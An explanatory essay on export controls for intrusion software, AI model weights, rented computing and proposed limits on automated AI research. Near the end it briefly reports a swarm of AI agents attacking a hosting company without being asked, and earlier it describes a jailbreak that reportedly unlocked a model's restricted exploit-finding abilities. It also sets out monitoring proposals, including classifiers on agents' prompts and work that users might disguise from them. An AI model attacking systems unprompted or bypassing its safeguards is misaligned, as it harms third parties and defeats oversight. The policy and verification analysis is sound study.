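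The rule requires a licence to send the listed items to any country except Canada, but a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), removes that requirement for most sales. The current text, in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, sets four tests, and an exporter who passes all of them can ship without telling BIS.

| Question | When the exporter needs a licence |
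|---|---|
| What is the item? | It generates, delivers or commands intrusion software, or is unpublished technology for developing it, and one of the later answers rules out the exception |
| Where is it going? | The country is under embargo, such as Iran or North Korea |
| Who will receive it? | A government body in any country on BIS's five lists of concern, or a private recipient in a country on the national security or arms embargo list, with exceptions for some recipients and purposes |
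| What does the exporter know? | The exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission |

The third question causes most of the difficulty. BIS keeps separate lists of countries that concern it for reasons of national security, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and arms embargoes. China and Russia are on several of them. Israel and Taiwan are on some too, so their government agencies can receive these items without a licence only for a few purposes, such as investigating an attack on a bank.

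"Government" includes people acting on a government's behalf. Since May 2022 the term has also covered airports, telecommunications companies and other utilities if a state owns 25% or more of their voting shares or can appoint most of the board. An exporter may therefore need to research a telephone company's shareholders before sending it a security tool.

Private recipients in China or Russia normally need a licence, except for banks and other financial firms, insurers, civilian hospitals and clinics, and subsidiaries of American companies. BIS had favoured the same groups in its 1998 encryption rule. Other private recipients in those countries can receive the items without a licence for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

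### One export that passes and one that fails

Under the 2015 proposal, the security administrator in the earlier example could not have received a penetration-testing tool from her American parent company unless it had a licence. Suppose she works in Shanghai and the tool has no encryption of its own. It delivers and commands intrusion software, so the first answer makes it a controlled item. But China is not under a full embargo, American subsidiaries like hers are one of the four favoured groups, and the company will test its own machines with its own permission, so headquarters can send her the tool immediately.

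BIS gives an example in its answers of a case where ACE stops applying. The head of incident response at an American company agrees to train the defenders of a corporate partner in a country on the national security list, and plans to bring controlled software and explain controlled techniques. ACE covers the partner's staff because they work for a private company and are responsible for repairing its systems. He then learns that a few officials of that country's government will attend, along with technical experts who advise the government. BIS says that he now needs a licence.

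Everyone in the room gets the same software and the same lesson, and the company's defenders could describe it all to the officials. The rule still has some value because it stops an American from giving a foreign government the tools directly, but an agency that badly wants them can probably get around the rule.

Sharing knowledge with officials is easier than sharing software. ACE has no general exception for helping a government on these lists repair its systems, but the exclusions in the technology entry apply to every recipient. An American researcher can therefore explain to a Chinese ministry how an exploit gets into its server so that the ministry can fix the flaw, but she would need a licence to send it the software that delivers the exploit.

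BIS decides other training cases by who receives the training, why, what they learn, and what they will do with it. Exercises in finding and repairing flaws can qualify, but teaching a foreign organisation to exploit a flaw for an attack cannot. A trainer can usually establish the first three factors, but has to take the customer's word for how the training will be used.

### What remains outside the rule

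The intrusion software rule covers the transfer of tools and technology, and BIS states that the regulations do not control services. According to BIS, a penetration tester in Ohio who runs his software from an American server against a client's network in Singapore is not exporting anything. If he first installs the software on the client's machines, he may need a licence or an exception, even though the technical result can be identical.

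The entries don't control exploits and spyware either. Some of these programs break into a machine and also direct other malicious programs, so they are both intrusion software and command tools. BIS treats them as intrusion software, which the new entries don't control. This follows the 2013 decision to leave malicious code itself off the list, but it gives designers a reason to put more of a system into the uncontrolled part. Military cyber weapons can still fall under the much stricter munitions rules.

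Many commercial testing tools contain encryption, so exporters do not use ACE for them, because the older encryption entry takes precedence. Removing or disabling the encryption moves a product to the new entry. Mondaq's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity* explains that exporters could at first have used the encryption exception to avoid ACE's knowledge test, so BIS added the same test to that exception in May 2022.

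That test can also cover sales that the buyer's law permits. Suppose an American company wants to sell spyware to the German police for searches that a judge has approved. The suspect has not agreed, so the company cannot use ACE, although Germany is a close ally. It has to apply for a licence, and officials can then weigh the purpose. This seems a sensible result for complete surveillance systems, and it does not depend on any further definition of spyware.

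### The European catch-all

The European Union put more weight on the harm the buyer intends. Its revised dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, took effect in September 2021. It kept the Wassenaar entries and added a catch-all control on unlisted products.

Article 5 applies to items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by collecting or analysing data from computer and telecommunications systems. An exporter needs authorisation if the national authority has told it that such an item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks reveal such a purpose, it must inform the authority, which decides whether to require authorisation.

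Under the American rules, a controlled tool needs a licence unless the exporter qualifies for the exception, while an unlisted surveillance product can be exported from Europe without a licence until an official intervenes or the exporter reports a problem. The European method spares most ordinary security work, because tools such as network scanners are not designed for covert surveillance of people. It also makes human rights an explicit ground for control, which the Wassenaar text never did.

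But the catch-all relies on officials learning about a sale before it happens. A company that checks its customers closely is more likely to find something it must report, which rewards companies that check less. The catch-all still includes a design-purpose test, so a company can argue that it built its product for managing networks and that the customer misused it.

### Naming the companies

On 4 November 2021, two weeks after publishing the intrusion software rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added four companies to the Entity List. Two were the Israeli firms NSO Group, which makes the phone spyware Pegasus, and Candiru. BIS listed the two because, according to its *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021), they had supplied spyware to governments that used it against officials, journalists, activists, academics and embassy workers.

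To make the decision, a committee of several departments needed only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the companies had acted against American interests or might do so. It did not have to determine whether Pegasus met the definition of intrusion software. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. BIS does not have to consult the public before adding one.

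Every American good, program or technology supplied to the four companies now needs a licence, even an ordinary laptop. No licence exception applies, and BIS will normally refuse applications. Unlike an item control, which restricts what a company can sell, the listing restricts what NSO can buy. American export rules cover Pegasus, an Israeli product, only if it contains enough controlled American content.

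Israel already had an item control. It is not a Wassenaar member, but Hinck notes that its law adopts the Wassenaar lists automatically. The control covered Pegasus, and Israel's defence ministry granted NSO licences to sell it. Better wording in the Wassenaar text would not have changed officials' view of the customers.

The other two companies were Positive Technologies, of Russia, and Computer Security Initiative Consultancy, of Singapore. BIS listed them for trafficking in "cyber exploits used to gain access to information systems". The Wassenaar entries had left out exploits to protect researchers, and the Entity List let BIS act against two exploit sellers without requiring anything of researchers in general. But the restriction is broad, applying to everything Positive Technologies buys even though the company also sells ordinary security products.

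BIS lists a company's other names along with the company. It gave seven aliases for Candiru, including Saito Tech and Grindavik Solutions. When it listed the makers of the Predator spyware in July 2023, it named separate companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia.

### Evidence of effect

The clearest results come from the companies that prompted the controls. Licensing made business harder for one of them, Hacking Team, but did not end the trade in its products. Italy withdrew the company's general export licence in 2016, so it had to apply for individual permission to sell outside the European Union. New owners later merged it into Memento Labs. In October 2025 the Russian security company Kaspersky linked Memento's spyware to attacks on targets in Russia and Belarus.

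German prosecutors used the new controls more forcefully. In May 2023 they charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling surveillance software to Turkey's intelligence service without the required licence. The group had already become insolvent. The case is probably the best evidence that the 2013 entries could be enforced against the kind of seller they were written for, although the charges came eight years after European controls began.

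NSO survived being put on the Entity List, and American investors took control of the company in October 2025 while it was still listed. The list restricts exports to a company but does not forbid investment in it. The listing had made NSO a less attractive partner for American firms, but its effect on the number of people under surveillance is unknown, because customers can change suppliers and governments rarely reveal what they buy.

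These cases suggest that the controls work best against a company that sells complete systems to governments, since it has a name, a contract and a support team. They are weak evidence about the spyware trade as a whole. A fall in licence applications could mean that companies had stopped selling spyware, had moved to a country with more lenient officials, or were selling it without applying. Counts of approvals and refusals would be hard to interpret for the same reason as the State Department's encryption figures.

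Estimates of the burden are also weak. BIS forecast that its 2021 rule would add 170 licence applications a year, costing exporters $2,520 in all. It based 120 of these on shipments recorded in 2020 under related entries. It had no trade data for the new intrusion entries, so it estimated the other 50 from $55.7 billion of telecommunications, computer and information services exports, assuming without explanation that 0.03% of the shipments would need a licence.

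The forecast also counts only the half-hour it takes to fill in each form, not the time a company spends deciding whether it needs one, which is what the complaints had been about. DLA Piper called ACE "highly fact-specific" and thought this would limit its use to a narrow subset of exports, although the rule allows exports to most countries. Hewlett-Packard's legal bill over the hacking contest in Japan was about 400 times BIS's annual estimate for the whole American economy, but that was under the older wording, and one company's bill is weak evidence of the average.

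The harm to research is even harder to measure. When a researcher decides not to email someone about a flaw, officials have no license application to count, and the flaw may stay open until somebody else finds it. The 2017 exclusions removed the main legal reason not to report, but they help only if researchers know about them and trust them. Many encryption vendors in the 1990s did not know about or did not trust the exclusions that applied to them.

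## Export controls on AI models and computing, 2025–2026

The encryption and intrusion software rules covered programs with a recognisable function. An AI model can do many jobs, and when American officials set out to control models in 2025, they began with the amount of computing used to train them.

### A threshold for model weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. It regulated exports of advanced chips country by country and added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of certain AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

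The entry covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single arithmetic steps). Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 10,000 of them would need about four months at full speed to reach the threshold, and longer in practice. Exporting the weights of these models to any country required a licence, although a licence exception allowed transfers to companies based in a group of close allies. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Multiple Rules Targeting Technology Sector* describes a companion rule that extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

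The rule applied this threshold only to closed weights, which the developer keeps private. Weights published for anyone to download were exempt, however much computing had gone into them. BIS also exempted closed models trained with less computing than the most powerful published one, since a licence would have achieved little when buyers could download something comparable. The threshold could therefore rise as published models improved. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes the threshold as adjustable.

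Because published weights were exempt, a company needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil but not to publish them for everyone, including that customer. The exemption still made sense if officials expected companies to keep their best models private for commercial reasons, as most leading American companies did.

The threshold was also harder to check than the old limits on encryption keys. The State Department could confirm a key length by sending a vendor some test data. An inspector could not tell from a file of weights how many operations had produced it, and would have had to rely on the developer's training records. Because the entry covered only weights, a company could keep them on its own servers and sell access to the model worldwide.

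According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), exporters generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, saying that it "stifled American innovation". The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed entry 4E091, its companion rule and the exception for allies. BIS stated then that the AI Diffusion Rule had "never been enforced", so there is no evidence of what the control would have caught or missed.

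### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Because the weights entry was dormant, the government had no working rule for which AI models needed a licence. In June 2026 it controlled two models by name.

Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with certain safeguards lifted, which Anthropic offered to a much smaller group of customers. The safeguards mainly limited Fable's cybersecurity work, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing exploits for them.

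In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026, based on a copy of the letter). The order applied worldwide, including to foreign nationals inside the United States, some of them Anthropic's own employees. Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

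Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The EAR let BIS inform a company that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. This notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, can be confidential and binds only the company that receives it.

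Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited this risk in the letter. He did not explain which military uses the models made possible, or why concern about a few countries' intelligence services justified a licence requirement that also covered civilians from other countries, such as a Canadian accountant.

The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the government said a trusted partner had found one that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos, and that CNN learned the partner was Amazon. Anthropic gave a much milder account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a small number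 of minor, already known flaws. It said the method amounted to little more than having Fable go through one particular codebase and repair the flaws it found. It added that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

Anthropic had an interest in giving this description, and the government had given it only verbal evidence, so it may not have known everything that worried officials. But if the description is accurate, the behaviour that led to the suspension was ordinary software maintenance. Programmers have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and attackers need the same information. Officials could not have stopped Fable from finding flaws for attackers without also stopping it from finding them for the people who maintain the code.

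The company said it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American users, whom the licence requirement did not restrict. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale. Business customers also had difficulty blocking only foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for internal tools and automated agents that sent requests to Fable, because a foreign employee might be using the model through one of them without knowing it.

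Because the department named specific models without defining what was dangerous about them, other companies could not tell whether their own models might be restricted next. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked the department whether other models, including those with public weights, had the same capability, and whether it had judged all of them by one standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law had not required one.

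### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick's order depended on treating a customer's use of the model as an export. Fable ran on remote computers, and users sent it text over the internet and received text back.

BIS had long treated remote access to computing as a service outside its rules. It concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and repeated in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS took the same view of software on an American server, provided that foreign users could not download the program or receive its code. Members of Congress had proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over such access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) treats the bill as a sign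 that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

The most detailed legal analysis is *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign national. The essay argues that a Fable user receives neither, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. It acknowledges that giving an Anthropic engineer direct access to the weights probably is a release.

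The government's best reply is that if a model's answers can carry its abilities abroad, selling access begins to resemble exporting the model a little at a time. This could happen through distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay's counterargument is that the same rules have not treated the possibility of slow extraction as a release before. The deemed export rule covers source code but leaves out object code, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from object code to something like the source code.

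That analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the policy question. Distillation may be much cheaper and more effective than reconstructing source code, and if so, Congress might want to treat it differently. Distillation also relies on large volumes of queries, which a supplier can watch for. That would support a limit on bulk use better than a ban on every foreign user.

Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a single answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. An explanation of how to build a listed missile component might qualify. This theory would at least tie the control to harm, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

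The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the publication exemption because Fable was so widely available. This argument is weaker than the essay's main one and fits poorly with it. If users receive only answers and never the software, it is hard to argue that Anthropic has published the software by letting them use it.

### How the suspension ended

Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Anthropic and the government were already negotiating, and the control was lifted in stages.

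| Period in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12 June | A limited group of customers | The general public |
| 12–26 June | Disabled for all customers | Disabled for all customers |
| From 26 June | Approved organisations and their foreign staff, and Anthropic's own foreign staff | Still disabled |
| From 1 July | Licence requirement gone; Anthropic begins restoring access | Licence requirement gone; Anthropic begins restoring access |

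Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick attached to his letter of 26 June a list of organisations that no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The model with fewer safeguards became available again first. This makes sense as an end-user test, since officials could examine a short list of power companies and security teams more closely than they could ever examine Fable's customers.

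Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with it on standards and releases for future models, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). The last promise resembles the 1996 bargain that let companies export 56-bit encryption if they committed to developing key recovery.

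OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without a formal order. At the government's request, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could make future controls more predictable by identifying the technical features that concern it and publishing them in a temporary category of the Commerce Control List, so that every developer would know what was controlled. BIS would then have to return to a technical threshold or a function test, and would face the difficulty of defining a dangerous ability, which the letters had avoided.

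### The limit on rented computing

BIS's next general rule controlled the chips. Since October 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. That requirement did not expressly mention rented computing. Chinese companies could apparently rent time on the same chips in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

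BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips or servers are going to a data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". Covered companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS decides applications case by case.

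A chip's total processing performance is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 15,832. The aggregate is the sum of all the chips' scores.

| Hardware | Score per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
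| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy more than twice as much, 26.9 million units a year, without a licence.

A company that rents computing power up to the limit has far less than the largest training runs need. At 16-bit precision, 12 million units amount to 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. A model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the old threshold for weights, would take more than four years to train at uninterrupted peak speed. A model that needed a thirtieth as much would take under two months, so the rule still allows a good deal of serious work.

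BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", sites that pool their work, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing its chips among connected buildings. Chips at unconnected sites apparently count separately. This distinction makes sense if the concern is training, because the chips training one large model must constantly exchange results. It is less effective against a company that only wants to run finished models for its users, which it can do from many separate sites.

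The rule also applies only to data centres outside the United States, because chips installed within the country have not been exported. It therefore does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Ohio from an American operator.

### The customer's parent and the customer's customer

The rule considers where the customer's ultimate parent is based, because a Chinese company could easily evade a test of the buyer's own location by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS also expects data centres to check for direct or indirect ownership or control, to catch companies that reorganise or spin off a business to escape the rule. For example, if a Singapore start-up with its own office, staff and bank account rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and its parent is in Shenzhen, the exporter who supplies those chips needs a licence.

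Control is harder to establish than ownership, as encryption exporters found in the 1990s. The new rule also covers computing provided "for" a covered company. When a data centre rents to a Korean firm with no Chinese owners, the exporter may still need a licence if the firm is training a model for a Chinese client, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

An exporter is liable only if it has "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. Ordinarily this favours sellers who ask few questions. To address this, BIS expects the seller to collect information about how the data centre checks its own customers. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, or cannot, BIS presumes the seller knows that the use is prohibited unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

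This shifts the burden of missing evidence to the seller. It probably also reduces the advantage of careless suppliers, which the European rules on surveillance tools had left in place. But it works only as well as the data centre's records. If a customer deceives the data centre, the exporter is deceived too, and its file will appear to be in order.

The control continues after the sale. If a data centre starts providing more than the permitted amount to covered companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. BIS gave operators already above the limit 90 days to obtain one. Operators can notice a change much more easily than chip makers because they know who is renting and how much.

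BIS also announced that the 2023 rule had always covered some rentals. It considered chips to be "for" a Chinese company if that company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing, and it advised exporters who had broken this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". Companies had relied for years on official advice that selling computing capacity was a service outside the regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule, because BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act and Congress had not passed it.

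### The exclusion for recommender systems

The rule lets covered companies rent any amount of computing on these chips for a "commercial recommender system", software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos appear next in a feed. BIS's reason is that such functions "do not pose the same national security threat". The same chips can train a language model, so the exclusion is a current example of a government trying to allow one use of general-purpose hardware while restricting another.

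To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" commercial products, services or content, based on information such as what a user has bought or watched. The definition excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. It therefore tests both design purpose and end use, and the word "exclusively" makes both tests strict. The earlier encryption rules were less strict because they were based on a product's primary function.

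The exporter has to take several steps to rely on the exclusion:

- It learns from the data centre who the covered customers are and what they will run.
- It files an online report with BIS describing the arrangement.
- It tells the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's permission, a duty described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
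- It keeps the records, because a data centre that cannot supply enough information triggers the presumption of knowledge.

These steps produce a documented claim about the chips' use, but they do not let the exporter see what the chips are doing. The customer knows this, and the data centre can observe some of it, such as how many chips work together and for how long. Training a recommender also takes large amounts of data, so a long run on many connected chips would not by itself show that the customer was training a language model.

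Suppose a Chinese online retailer rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to rank its products, and later moves 200 of them to a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions. The chatbot generates new content, so those 200 chips no longer qualify for the exclusion for recommenders. They total about 3.2 million units, well below the limit. Holland & Knight describes the exclusion as covering computing that a data centre provides exclusively for recommenders, which suggests that the other 800 chips would remain excluded. WilmerHale describes it as applying when the data centre provides computing power "only" for a recommender. On that reading all 1,000 chips might count, which would put the retailer over the limit at 15.8 million units.

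It is also unclear how much the exclusion helps a retailer that uses most of a data centre, because BIS put the exclusion in the new control and interprets the 2023 rule as already covering a majority user. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027.

The line between ranking and generating may become harder to apply. Some newer recommenders use the same kind of neural network as a language model and predict the next item a shopper will want much as a language model predicts the next word. These systems would presumably qualify for the exclusion because they only suggest products. If a retailer also had one write product descriptions, the exclusion would no longer apply, even though the chips, the customer and most of the code would be the same.

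## Proposals to limit automated AI research, 2025–2026

Export rules do not apply to an American company that uses its own model, on its own machines in the United States, to build its next model. Since late 2025, researchers, legislators and the head of one AI company have proposed rules for the research itself. The strictest would halt it worldwide, perhaps for decades, and the mildest is a two-week wait that Anthropic has imposed on itself.

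| Proposal | What it restricts | Main test | Coding agents already on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft international agreement, November 2025 | Research that brings superintelligence closer, and large training runs | Function, with a computing threshold for training | Stay in use on monitored chips, without stronger successors |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Building superintelligence; for a time, all advanced AI development | Function (what the AI can do) | Probably stay on sale; replacements depend on what "advanced" means |
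| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | Use of a new frontier model in research on stronger models, for 60 to 90 days | End use | Unaffected |
| Anthropic's own rule, November 2026 | The same use, for 14 days | End use | Unaffected |

### A draft treaty on restricted research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper defines superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Scher and colleagues work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and believe that developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe before somebody builds it.

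The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold, and require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips (a set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models, which the draft allows, and not training large new ones.

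A limit on computing alone would weaken every year. The researchers cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three annually. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would need about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> in three years. A single discovery can reduce the requirement by more than a typical year's progress. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut it by an estimated factor of 7.2.

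Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities or dramatically reduce the computing it needs
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for staying under the computing thresholds
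- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The article permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. An international body would sort restricted research into a "controlled" class, which governments would monitor, and a "prohibited" class.

The draft's restriction depends mostly on function, but it covers ideas, whose function is hard to know in advance. Suppose two engineers use the same coding agent. One repairs a hospital's appointment system, which the draft does not restrict. The other tests whether a new way of ordering training data lets a language model learn with fewer operations. Whether the draft restricts her work depends on the size of the saving, which her experiment is meant to measure. The draft also sets no numerical threshold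 for "significantly" or "dramatically".

Article VIII also reverses the publication exemption. Governments would have to stop people from publishing, teaching or funding prohibited research.

Scher and colleagues concede that the boundary is unsettled. They write that prohibiting broad categories of research is challenging when the know-how has already spread through the private sector, and that the categories would have to change with conditions. They leave the definitions to a Research Controls division, which could revise them. Makers of encryption software faced a similar arrangement when the State Department could change the 40-bit conditions through its newsletter. The draft would at least require its division to answer researchers' questions.

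Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. The international division could interview people who used to do restricted work, track their employment, and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. The researchers think this is feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Counting people will become less informative as AI systems do more of the research.

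The commentary on Article VIII lists the American munitions rules on encryption as a precedent, and describes them as having prevented wider private development and use of cryptography until 1996. That overstates their effect, since they governed exports and not domestic use. The commentary's other example, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, is a closer precedent. It makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. No court has settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish how the hydrogen bomb works. An American ban on publishing training methods would also face the argument that Daniel Bernstein made about encryption code.

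Existing coding agents could stay in service because the researchers judged in August 2025 that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. That judgement looks weaker now. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR attributed most of the company's acceleration to AI. A government adopting the draft now would have to consider what people do with existing agents, and Scher and colleagues say that controls on the use of models would be more invasive than controls on training.

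### Checks on code, prompts and training runs

Aaron Scher, the draft's lead author, took up enforcement the following year in a workshop paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). He examines how governments could tell whether others were complying with a treaty, and deliberately leaves open which research it should restrict. He describes 28 mechanisms, some of which are not ready for use and some of which may be undesirable.

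AI research often uses too few chips to be detected. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s, or their equivalent, to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so a group that wants to advance the frontier eventually needs more chips, which are easier to detect.

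For companies that declare themselves, Scher favours automated checks. One is an AI system that reads all of a company's production and research code and reports only whether it has found restricted work, such as a new training algorithm. This would protect trade secrets better than human inspectors could. Inspectors would still need proof that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

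Another check would apply directly to coding agents. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, would check the prompts, commands and outputs of every model on monitored chips for restricted research. AI companies already use such classifiers to catch people seeking help with biological weapons. Scher expects that adding AI research to the list of prohibited uses would be fairly easy, but that proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring is complete would be very difficult. Users might also disguise their work. He says less about honest customers whose ordinary work resembles research. A games studio and an AI laboratory could both ask to make a matrix calculation run faster, often in the same words.

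Scher also proposes reviewing the code of large training runs for undisclosed methods. A secret group might invent a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would probably want a large cluster to get the full benefit, and inspectors could find the new method there. This check seems the most promising of the three because inspectors would examine what a program does when it trains a model and would not have to guess why someone wrote it. It would miss a group with enough hidden chips to train the model in secret.

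Other mechanisms rely on people. Researchers could register their plans before starting, which would mainly prevent accidental violations. Auditors could work full time inside companies, as American inspectors have at nuclear power plants since 1978. Governments could also pay informants. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the best way to find covert projects.

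One of Scher's examples would restrict coding ability itself. An agreement might require that code make up no more than 5% of a model's training data and that the model score below some limit on tests of AI research. Both are technical thresholds, and an inspector could check the share of code if the developer could prove what data it had used. But a model trained under that cap would probably write worse code for banks as well as for AI laboratories. Encryption exporters faced the same tradeoff in the 1990s, when the 40-bit limit weakened the software for everyone who bought it. Scher also notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so a low score would not be conclusive.

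Scher calls the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 listing of "intrusion software" the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software. The precedent fits his purpose poorly because the members deliberately left intrusion software itself uncontrolled and had to rewrite the entries on related tools within a few years.

He guesses that a credible criminal ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. He also warns that governments could use the same mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

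### The waiting period

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development without halting it. His reasons were that AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress since about the summer, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, who could then verify any commitment to slow down.

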